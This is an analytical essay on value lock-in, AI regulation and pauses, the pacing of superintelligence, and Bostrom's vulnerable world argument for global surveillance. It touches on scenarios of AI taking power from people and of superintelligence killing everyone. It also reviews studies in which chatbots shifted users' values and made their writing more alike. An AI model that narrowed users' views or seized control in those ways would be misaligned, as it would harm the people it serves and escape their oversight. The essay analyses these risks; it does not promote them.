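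A regime need not have every safeguard in place at the start, because it can use each secure period to prepare for a longer one. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it leads to permanence depends on how quickly the risk of losing control falls. Suppose a government has a 10% chance of losing control in its first ten years, and each later period is twice as long as the last but carries the same 10% risk. The government then has about a 12% chance of lasting twenty periods, or roughly ten million years, but it will certainly fall in the end. If the risk also halves with each period, the government has about an 81% chance of never falling. In a footnote, MacAskill gives the general condition that the risk per year has to shrink faster than 1/*t*, where *t* is the time that has passed.

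### The estimate that variance will fall by a third

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. He thinks most of that fall will come from causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. He offers the figure as his own view and does not derive it.

Variance measures how widely the possible results spread around their average. If three fair coin tosses, far apart in time, will each make the future one unit better or worse, the variance today is 3. After the first toss it is 2, a fall of a third, and most of the outcome is still open. The expected fall would be the same if there were a 1 in 3 chance that this century settles everything and a 2 in 3 chance that it settles nothing. MacAskill's figure is compatible with both cases, but a dynamist should find the second much more alarming, because it includes a large chance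 of entering an absorbing state.

A fall in the variance of the future's value isn't necessarily a loss. If every country secured free elections for good, the variance would fall because the worst futures had become unlikely. Variance in value is also only loosely related to variety. A thousand very different societies might all be about equally good, so uncertainty about which of them will exist would add almost nothing to the variance. The estimate is best read as a rough claim that this century will decide an unusually large share of how good the future is, with two-thirds of the variance still remaining in 2100.

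### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson, who regards AIs as humanity's descendants, reviewed MacAskill's book in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He thinks MacAskill confuses two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids any departure from them. In the other, nobody takes over, but competition in a stable environment gradually makes the fittest values the most common.

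Hanson doubts that immortality would make anyone's values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, but their values often change a great deal, as do those of individuals during a single lifetime. Software doesn't age as bodies do, but programmers keep changing what it does, and it "consistently rots". He also sees good reasons to doubt that an AGI would keep its values in a separate part of its mind that nothing else could affect.

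The comparison with organisations would not apply to an institution run by loyal AI, so software is a better comparison. Engineers have to alter even a perfectly preserved program to keep up with changes in the machines and other programs around it. A regime that wanted to keep inventing would likewise have to keep updating its AI, and the AI's values could drift with each update. If that is right, values would be harder to lock in if a society stayed inventive.

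Stable values alone would not produce a takeover. Hanson points out that biologists until recently thought of individual bacteria as immortal, yet they compete all the time. The only route to world domination he finds in MacAskill's book is a sudden leap by a single AI, which he has long considered unlikely. MacAskill's later essay relies less on such a leap. Its scenarios include parents designing their children and countries binding themselves by treaty, neither of which requires a conqueror. Hanson adds that even a power that ruled everything from Earth would meet alien competitors in about a billion years.

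### If free competition settled values

The second process should worry dynamists more, because, like gradual disempowerment, it works through competition. If one culture grows only 1% a year faster than another that starts at the same size, the slower one will have less than 1% of the total after 500 years. If competition always rewarded the same few traits, everyone with power would eventually have them.

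In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He gives the rise of agriculture as a past example. He thinks a world government, strong coordination between states, or a strong advantage for defenders could each in principle prevent such a future, and he finds it hard to see what else would.

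Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, responded to a similar objection from Hanson's blog in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, where he uses "dynamism" to mean the opposite of lock-in. He describes three possible long-run futures: governments might lock in whatever they like, competition might fill the galaxy with beings that do little except strive for resources, or the future might stay truly unpredictable. Karnofsky suspects that the unpredictable future may need deliberate protection against the other two.

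The competitive future would count as lock-in on either definition. The range of likely values would be narrow, and it would be almost impossible to change because anyone who adopted gentler values would lose ground to those who had not. Everybody might see the mistake and still be unable to fix it. A dynamist who values competition because it helps people learn would have no reason to welcome such a future.

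But Hanson's argument assumes a stable environment, and life on Earth has never had one for long. After nearly four billion years of competition, life still includes forms as different as oaks, squid and fungi, partly because each new species creates niches for others. If Postrel is right that people will not run out of useful combinations, the traits that succeed will also keep changing, although a few general ones, such as a drive to expand, might succeed in every environment.

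Competition might also stop selecting among values. If a well-aligned AI can build factories and weapons equally well for a monk and a conqueror, neither set of values gives its owner much advantage, provided the monk is willing to expand. The groups that were powerful at the start would then stay powerful. So competition could reduce values to a few or preserve the initial ones, but either way it would not keep producing new values that people had reason to prefer.

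AI might let rivals end the contest by agreement. Karnofsky suggests that the major powers could divide up the galaxy and promise never to enter one another's territory. Such promises usually fail because nobody can enforce them for long, but countries could bind themselves with the kind of AI-enforced compromise that Finnveden and colleagues suggest for rival rulers. MacAskill adds that each country would need to verify that all of the others' military and police AI obeyed the treaty, which would require understanding the inner workings of AI systems much better than anyone does now.

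A treaty like that would address Hanson's point that competition causes continual change. It could also protect variety if it guaranteed many separate societies and the right to move between them. But each government, safe from its neighbours, would be freer to lock in the values of everyone inside its borders. An agreement that nobody can break is also itself locked in, a difficulty MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox.

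### Whether AI already narrows opinion

Nobody has observed global value lock-in. Researchers have studied whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, make people think and write more alike, which would be a much weaker effect.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suspect a feedback loop. LLMs learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users, and then learn from those users again. In their mathematical model, one LLM and a group of users try to estimate an unknown number. Each user takes measurements, forms an opinion and tells the LLM, which combines all the opinions and reports back. Users treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what they said earlier. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and the next round repeats the error. The group becomes confident of a false answer when

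(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

N is the number of participants, including the LLM. λ₁ is the weight the LLM gives to each user's opinion, and λ₂ is the weight users give to the LLM's, where 1 means as much as their own. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 for both are enough for lock-in. Below the threshold, new measurements outweigh the opinions that users and the LLM repeat to each other, and everyone approaches the truth.

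With 100 million users, weights of just over 0.0001 would be enough, so the model seems to imply that any popular chatbot would inevitably lead its users into error. This result is more likely to reflect a flaw in the model than to predict what will happen. Qiu and colleagues note that people give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, and that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge counteract the effect. The users in the model also never talk to one another or realise that the chatbot is repeating their own views.

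The same team then had 100 copies of a small LLM play people with opinions on four contentious topics. Each copy repeatedly consulted an "authority", an additional copy that could see the whole group's views. On all four topics, the group converged near one extreme. But LLMs are poor substitutes for people here. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) reports that people changed their beliefs less than LLMs did, and that the two sets of changes were only weakly correlated.

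For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. Diversity fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one, as one would expect from a feedback loop. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

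Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The measure is also limited because it records only what people bring up, and two users who both ask about abortion may hold opposite views of it.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas and to fill in a standard values questionnaire. For the second of three dilemmas, some participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the rest read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers had told the chatbots not to recommend anything or argue for any value, but people who used them still shifted towards personal interests and away from social ones by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, compared with the readers. All three chatbots moved people in much the same direction. By the third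 dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. The researchers detected no sign that participants' values or advice had become more alike.

The effects on writing look stronger. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use an LLM. Essays that took no side were nearly 70% more common among heavy users. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use the LLM, so people without firm views may have relied on it more. A second test avoids this problem by taking 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars and comparing the students' own revisions with those of three LLMs given the same expert feedback. The students' changes were small and varied in direction, while the LLMs made large changes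 in a common direction and altered the meaning even when told only to correct the grammar.

Abdulhai and colleagues also examined peer reviews from a leading AI conference, 21% of which were AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave scores a point higher on average and put less weight on whether the research was clear or significant. This is more directly relevant to dynamism than style is, because peer review is one way scientists find each other's mistakes.

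Some of the sameness comes from how people use LLMs. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, put 100 open-ended questions to seven models and found that giving a model a simple role captured most of the available gain in diversity, while adding more personal detail did not consistently help. Researchers disagree about whether tailoring a model to each user would help. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models conditions in which tailoring preserves differences between writers. Qiu and colleagues think it would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. That would keep some variety in the population but would not help any single user notice an error.

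All of this is far from permanent. The shift in values faded within one task, and the WildChat data cover about a year. Users can change their prompts or stop using a chatbot, and companies replace their models every few months. Value lock-in would require every powerful actor to stay within a narrow range of values for millions of years, which no experiment on chatbot users could show.

A brief narrowing of opinion could have lasting effects if it came at the wrong time. Suppose officials are drafting a constitution that AI will enforce, and they all use similar models to prepare their arguments and review one another's drafts. They might miss an objection that a more varied group would have raised. Their opinions could diverge again within a year, but by then the AI would already be enforcing the text.

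## Whether regulation is a smaller and reversible loss

Premise 4 is that regulation ordinarily does less harm than extinction, stable totalitarianism or value lock-in, and that governments can undo it. But "regulation" covers everything from a reporting requirement to a worldwide prohibition, and rules differ in how much they restrict, how widely they apply and how hard they are to repeal. The premise could therefore be true of some rules and false of others. A one-year ban on criticising the government might do more harm than a permanent ban on one kind of aircraft. The government could use that year to make its ban on criticism permanent, whereas the aircraft ban would leave people free to correct almost everything else.

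### Two precautions from the 1970s

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes from cancer viruses, or new resistance to antibiotics, might escape from a laboratory. Biologists generally complied, though no law required them to. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with safeguards matched to the risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on this approach in June 1976. It relaxed the guidelines in late 1978 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. In October 1982 US regulators approved insulin made by engineered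 bacteria, so the pause can't have held the technology back for long.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over US land in 1973. It had good reason to worry about noise. In 1964 it had subjected Oklahoma City to more than 1,200 sonic booms in six months, and about a quarter of residents said they could never learn to live with them. But the FAA limited speed instead of noise, so even a quiet supersonic airliner would have been illegal. In June 2025, 52 years after the ban took effect, President Trump ordered the agency to repeal it and write a noise standard instead.

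The FAA could have changed its rule through its ordinary procedures at any time. The ban probably lasted because it prevented people from getting the evidence and building the support they needed to change it. The FAA allowed test flights by special permission, but manufacturers had little reason to develop a quiet aircraft that airlines couldn't use over land, and few passengers complained that no such aircraft existed. Under the NIH guidelines, by contrast, biologists kept doing experiments and could show that the feared accidents weren't happening. Universities and new companies also had a strong interest in looser rules.

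Two cases can't show how often rules outlast their purpose, and the rules on recombinant DNA could have stayed strict for longer. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, imposed its own moratorium on some recombinant DNA research for about seven months from July 1976. Congress considered binding legislation in 1977 but never passed it. A statute would probably have been harder to relax than guidelines the NIH could revise itself.

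### Powers that outlast an emergency

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments rarely give back all the power they take in a crisis. By his account, the US government grew during both world wars and the Great Depression, and shrank after each, but never to the size it would have been without the crisis. Laws passed in one emergency also remained available for the next. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917, and Franklin Roosevelt used it in March 1933, in peacetime, to close the country's banks. Higgs attributes much of this to ideological change, as people who have lived under new powers come to think of them as normal.

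Federal spending only weakly supports Higgs's claim. It rose from about 10% of national output in 1940 to over 40% in 1944, but fell back to about 11% by 1948. Most rationing and price controls ended within two years of the war. Higgs answers that spending is a poor measure of a government's authority, and the evidence on authority supports him better. In 1973 a Senate committee found that the United States had been in a declared state of emergency since 1933, and that 470 legal provisions gave presidents extra powers as a result. Congress then passed a law under which emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them. Presidents went on renewing the emergency declared in 1979, during the Iranian hostage crisis, for more than forty years. An expiry date therefore achieves little if one official can extend it without political consequences.

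If Higgs is right, dynamists should most fear the AI rules that a frightened government would adopt after a disaster. That gives them some reason to accept modest rules beforehand, if those rules make a disaster less likely. But modest rules also create agencies and legal definitions that a government could expand in a panic.

### AI rules and voluntary delays

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue but requires them to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Neither law requires a company to get permission before training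 a model.

Both laws restrict very little, and an ordinary act of the state legislature could repeal either. Like the NIH guidelines, they let the work continue while producing evidence about its dangers. SB 53 also requires a state agency to review its main definitions every year. Premise 4 seems clearly true of laws like these, provided they do something to reduce the risk.

Anthropic has voluntarily accepted a stronger restriction. It delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. In the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic said it wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports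 that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help make later models more capable.

These delays would affect AI progress much less than their length suggests. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which suggests that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. That figure is probably a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks.

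*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests that the law should require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The effect is modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) makes a stronger proposal, which would let companies use no more than 15% of their computing power to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would gain a year. They don't expect a year to be enough, and would use it to set up a more lasting arrangement.

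If a rule delays AI by only a few days, dynamists lose very little, but they may also gain very little safety. Anthropic's delay could still be worthwhile if the company uses the six weeks to make the model much harder to steal, since that benefit does not depend on slowing anyone else. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when he wants the car to stop.

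### What would end an indefinite halt?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it soon, so they want a worldwide ban on advanced AI and on research into better AI algorithms. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that their proposed treaty has no end date, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Their ban would be far more restrictive than the other measures and much harder to end.

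| Measure | What it restricts | Where it applies | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Certain experiments | Worldwide, voluntarily | The scientists themselves |
| Supersonic ban, 1973 | All civil supersonic flight over land | United States | The FAA |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Secrecy about risks and incidents | Large developers in two states | Each state's legislature |
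| Anthropic's delay, 2026 | One training run | One company | Anthropic |
| A treaty with no end date | Advanced AI and research towards it | Worldwide | The governments that signed it |

Some supporters of a halt say when it should end. An October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Lifland wants to prevent existentially dangerous AI from being developed until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. But if negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

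Such conditions are better than none, but somebody has to decide when they are met. Researchers could study alignment on existing models during a halt. If the results did not carry over to more capable systems, the halt, like the FAA's ban, would prevent the experiments that might show it was safe to lift.

The voting rule could matter as much as the evidence. Suppose ten governments review a halt on AI development, and each independently has an 80% chance of wanting to resume. If all ten must agree to end the halt, it has only an 11% chance of ending. If all ten must agree to continue the halt, it will almost certainly end. But this second rule would be dangerous if AI was still unsafe, because the halt would have an 89% chance of ending even if each government had only a 20% chance of wanting to resume.

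Bostrom describes how people could keep extending a pause without ever deciding to make it permanent. At each planned launch date, they might reason that one more delay would be safer. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they will also have less to lose by waiting than the old and the sick. Competition would normally stop this. If one company pauses while it is ahead, for example, its pause ends when a rival catches up. A tightly enforced global agreement would remove that pressure.

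A permanent halt might itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's standards. His 2002 paper lists "crunches", in which people survive but never develop much further, perhaps because a world government or another static social order has stopped technological progress. He later called this outcome permanent stagnation. He thought crunches much less likely than sudden extinction, but said they would need a closer look if progress slowed substantially.

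Under a ban on superintelligence, people could still invent vaccines, aircraft and forms of government. Bostrom would count the ban as stagnation if humanity could not reach its full potential without superintelligence. A dynamist who accepts premise 1 would instead ask whether people could correct the ban if it was a mistake. They could if they kept the power to criticise and repeal it, even if they took a century to do so. The ban would fall under premise 2 if its enforcers could silence critics and could not be removed.

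### Finding antidotes sooner

Even an easily repealed rule might do more harm than good if slower progress leaves the world in danger for longer. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok makes this argument using Bostrom's urn, in which each ball is an invention and the black balls are fatal. Tabarrok adds that some white balls are antidotes to the black ones. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment, for instance, would make engineered viruses much less dangerous, and growing wealth makes safety easier to afford.

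In Tabarrok's simplest case, the urn contains one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, there is a 50% chance that the black ball comes first, but they are safe if they draw both at once. He concludes that progress should be wide, with many people inventing at the same time.

Drawing several balls at a time helps much less in a larger urn. If there are 100 balls and people draw ten at a time, a black ball still has about a 45% chance of coming out in an earlier batch than its antidote. With ten black balls, each with its own antidote, and one draw at a time, every antidote would come out before its black ball only about once in a thousand tries. So if black balls kill immediately, a civilisation with several of them in its urn is probably doomed however it draws.

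Tabarrok's case for speed is stronger, because many dangerous inventions do not cause a catastrophe immediately. Suppose an invention creates a 1% risk of catastrophe every year until somebody finds the antidote, which is fifty inventions away. The chance of surviving until then is about 61% at one invention a year and about 78% at two.

This reasoning holds only if every danger has an antidote, the antidote depends more on further inventions than on the passage of time, and people have a chance to use it before the catastrophe. Tabarrok also starts by assuming that people can't tell dangerous inventions from safe ones in advance. If they can, they should delay the dangerous ones and look for the antidotes first. He accepts this in principle but doubts that governments would do it accurately. His example is a ban on a cheaper laser method of enriching uranium. Companies that wanted to produce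 nuclear power would obey the ban, while a country like North Korea could ignore it and make weapons.

### Risk per year and risk per invention

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, put the case for speed more exactly. Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the yearly risk of catastrophe at that level, and Ȧ the speed at which technology advances. The chance of never having a catastrophe is e⁻ˣ, where the cumulative risk X is

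X = ∫ δ(Aₜ) dt = ∫ [δ(A) / Ȧ] dA.

The first integral adds up the risk over time, and the second adds up the same risk over levels of technology. If technology advances twice as fast at every level, people spend half as long at each one, and X falls by half. If X was 1, halving it raises the chance of survival from 37% to 61%. But if the yearly risk never falls towards zero, X is infinite, and the chance of survival stays at zero even at double the speed.

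Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the yearly risk to fall eventually because richer people are willing to give up more for safety, since extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. With good policy, the risk could rise at first and then decline, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". In the original 2020 version of the paper, Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity might now be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. He added that if the danger grew quickly enough with the size of the economy, an eventual catastrophe might be unavoidable.

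A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of the 2020 version, objected that if growth stopped for a thousand years, nobody would be inventing new dangers, so the yearly risk should drop. That is true of some dangers but not others. Existing nuclear stockpiles create what economists call state risk, which recurs every year even if nobody invents anything. The first atomic bomb test was what they call a transition risk, which people took once.

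If each invention carries the same transition risk at any speed, going faster only brings the danger sooner. If haste makes each invention more dangerous, faster growth raises transition risk, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). In that case, the best speed is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

The table uses hypothetical numbers to show the total risk per invention. State risk per invention is the yearly risk divided by the number of inventions a year, and transition risk rises in proportion to speed.

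| Inventions per year | State risk 0.1% a year, transition risk 0.4% × speed | State risk 0.4% a year, transition risk 0.1% × speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.04% | 4.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.40% | 0.85% |
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 0.85% | 0.40% |

A society that makes one invention a year should halve that rate in the first case and double it in the second. Slowing almost to a stop would be a mistake in both cases. According to the December 2025 abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

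Which case is closer to reality depends on where the danger comes from. Ord guessed in 2020 that there was about a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century, against about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. If he was even roughly right, most of the risk comes from technology people haven't built yet, which favours developing it more slowly.

The result that acceleration lowers risk also applies to growth in every kind of technology at once, so it does not imply that slowing down AI alone would be dangerous. It also depends on governments responding reasonably well to new dangers. Suppose a government always takes ten years to deal with a new danger, however fast inventions arrive. People would then be exposed to each danger for ten years, and faster growth would not reduce that part of the risk.

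AI is a special case because it might protect people from the dangers of other technologies. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers the argument for building superintelligence early so that it can guard against later dangers such as engineered viruses. The main problem is that building it early leaves less time to learn how to align it. Doing so makes sense only if the risks it would prevent are greater than the extra risk from misaligned AI.

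### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom's recent work on timing starts with what people alive today lose by waiting for superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that superintelligence could cure aging and raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If so, launching it immediately would increase people's expected lifespans as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97%.

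The choice is usually between launching now and launching later, when it might be safer. If safety work reduces the risk at a steady rate, his equations imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the yearly risk afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the danger from AI declines. If that danger falls by 10% a year, people should launch once the risk of killing everyone is down to about 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, they should wait about eight months. From the same starting point, they should wait about three years if the danger falls by 30% a year, but just over one year if it falls by 90%, because the risk is soon low enough to launch. If the danger falls by only 1% a year, they should launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk too little to justify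 the delay.

A dynamist who wants to keep the future open should not use these results as they stand, because they count only the lives of people who already exist. Bostrom says in a note at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he planned to work out which timing would minimise existential risk, but left that for later work. The same formula gives a rough idea of how much this would change the answer. Suppose people want only to maximise humanity's chance of survival, face a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes, and expect superintelligence to remove that risk. If the danger from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they should wait about 29 years, until it is below 1%. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also counts humanity's survival and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be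 worth taking.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, the timing of a pause matters as well as its length. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the actual system and use its help. He therefore favours moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one version, developers keep testing the system, launch it fairly soon if it passes, and wait if it fails. Dynamists should find this more attractive than a fixed date, though it helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, objects that Bostrom's paper mostly argues for rushing towards superintelligence. The most doubtful part of Bostrom's plan is the assumption that competing companies would stop when deployment was most profitable.

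Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire. Governments might exempt military projects, so that AI development continued with less public oversight. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advanced very suddenly when the pause ended. A pause that came too early might also make people less willing to accept one later, when it would do more good.

### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up some technologies more than others. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he called this "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy. He argues that when defending is easier than attacking, people can live safely without a strong central authority, much as mountains helped Switzerland keep its independence. He would therefore put more effort into technologies such as air filters, early detection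 of new diseases, software that is hard to hack, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true.

Building defences is the easiest response to AI risk for a dynamist to accept. Many people can work on them without anyone's permission, and a failed air filter harms hardly anyone. This approach also answers part of Tabarrok's worry about regulation, because a government that funds antidotes does not have to decide which inventions to ban. It supports moving quickly wherever a defence can be ready before the attack it is meant to stop. It works less well for discoveries that help both attackers and defenders, such as an AI that finds security flaws, because attackers can exploit the flaws before everyone has fixed their software.

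Better filters and safer software would also do little against a superintelligence that could find ways around them, and there may not be time to build enough defences. Buterin accepted this in a follow-up essay in January 2025, writing that people might have to slow down dangerous technology as well as speed up useful technology. He preferred to start with rules making companies and users liable for harm. If those were not enough, he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment.

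In one version, the most powerful AI chips would work only if three international bodies approved their use every week. Each approval would have to cover all of the chips or none, so nobody could use the system to shut down only a rival. A pause would be easy to reverse, because the chips would start working again once all three bodies approved. But any one of them could prolong the pause by refusing, so whether it ended would depend on the people who controlled the system.

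## When preventing catastrophe requires permanent control

Buterin's proposed limits on computing power would last a year or two. If a danger never goes away, the controls against it can't end either. A system that could stop every dangerous act anywhere in the world might also be able to stop anyone from changing or removing it. People who built it to prevent extinction could end up with stable totalitarianism.

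### The urn and the black ball

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes the best-known case for such controls. It compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks luck, more than careful policy, explains why nobody has yet drawn a black one.

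His main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of uranium or plutonium in a form that is very hard to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could make one from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too. A government could close every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. It could confiscate glass but would miss some. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people today.

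Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no global body can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few wanting to cause mass destruction. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

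He describes several ways in which a technology could be a black ball, and they call for different remedies.

| Problem | Bostrom's example | What could prevent disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Almost anyone can cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Very effective policing in every country |
| Powerful states gain by attacking | A first strike that destroys all of an enemy's missiles | Global governance |
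| Many people each do a little harm | Global warming of 15 or 20 °C | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
| A technology has a hidden fatal flaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution beforehand |

Only the first problem clearly calls for mass surveillance. Bostrom finds other ways of dealing with it too weak. Giving up invention altogether would itself be an existential catastrophe. Avoiding a few dangerous lines of research is sensible but may only delay the problem.

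Making people less violent would help surprisingly little. Suppose that 8,000 people want to cause mass destruction, and nobody knows whether a new weapon would need one willing attacker or 10,000 to devastate civilisation, with each factor of ten in that range equally likely. Halving the number of attackers would prevent disaster only if the number needed lay between 4,000 and 8,000, which has a probability of about 7.5%. Bostrom estimates that the risk would fall by 5% to 10%.

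The remaining option is policing. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a neck-worn device with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output.

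If one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every country would have to take part in the surveillance needed to prevent it. Bostrom writes that other states would have grounds for complaint against a country that refused because it valued privacy, even if that country was otherwise well governed. People who disliked the surveillance would therefore be unable to escape it by moving to another country.

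Governments might also have to build a surveillance system before they knew they needed it. Bostrom points out that only hours or days might pass between a discovery and its first misuse, while the system would take years to set up. He suggests they could build it in advance and leave it mostly unused, but he admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", which is a risk even if nobody intends to use the system that way.

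Bostrom calls his argument a pro tanto reason for more surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and he gives no overall verdict. He warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology could be "game over for political progress", because it might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way. Toner later used nearly the same words about an AI catastrophe.

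### Judging the remedy in every possible world

Toner says that when she criticises the paper, people often ask whether she thinks black balls aren't real or has some other way to deal with them. She answers that if they are real, humanity is probably doomed anyway. She also thinks AI safety researchers concentrate too much on solutions to black balls and too little on how bad those solutions would be if black balls don't exist. Many technologies may be dark grey, meaning that how dangerous they are depends on how society handles them.

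Bostrom answers the complaint about worlds without black balls by saying that the strength of his reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, so a reader who thinks the hypothesis improbable should give the reason little weight. But he says almost nothing about the costs, on the grounds that they are already well known, and leaves others to weigh them against his reason.

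His definition of devastation matters a lot to that comparison. He counts any event that kills at least 15% of the world's population, or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. Losing 15% of the population would now mean about 1.2 billion deaths, far worse than anything in modern history, but the survivors could rebuild and learn from it. Under premise 2, a loss belongs in the same category as extinction only if it permanently ends correction. A permanent surveillance state might meet that condition even if the disaster it prevented would not have.

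Suppose, for illustration, that a surveillance system would stop 80% of black-ball disasters but has a 5% chance of turning into a permanent tyranny.

| Black-ball disaster without the system | Chance of permanent loss without it | Chance of permanent loss with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% likely, always permanent | 10% | 6.9% |
| 5% likely, always permanent | 5% | 6.0% |
| 10% likely, permanent one time in ten | 1% | 5.2% |

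In the last row, the system makes permanent loss about five times as likely, but it might still be worth having because it would probably save a huge number of lives. Bostrom lowered the threshold because even people who distrust surveillance would presumably accept more of it to stop whole regions from being destroyed. That may well be true, but they would accept it to save lives, and their acceptance would not show that the system protects an open future.

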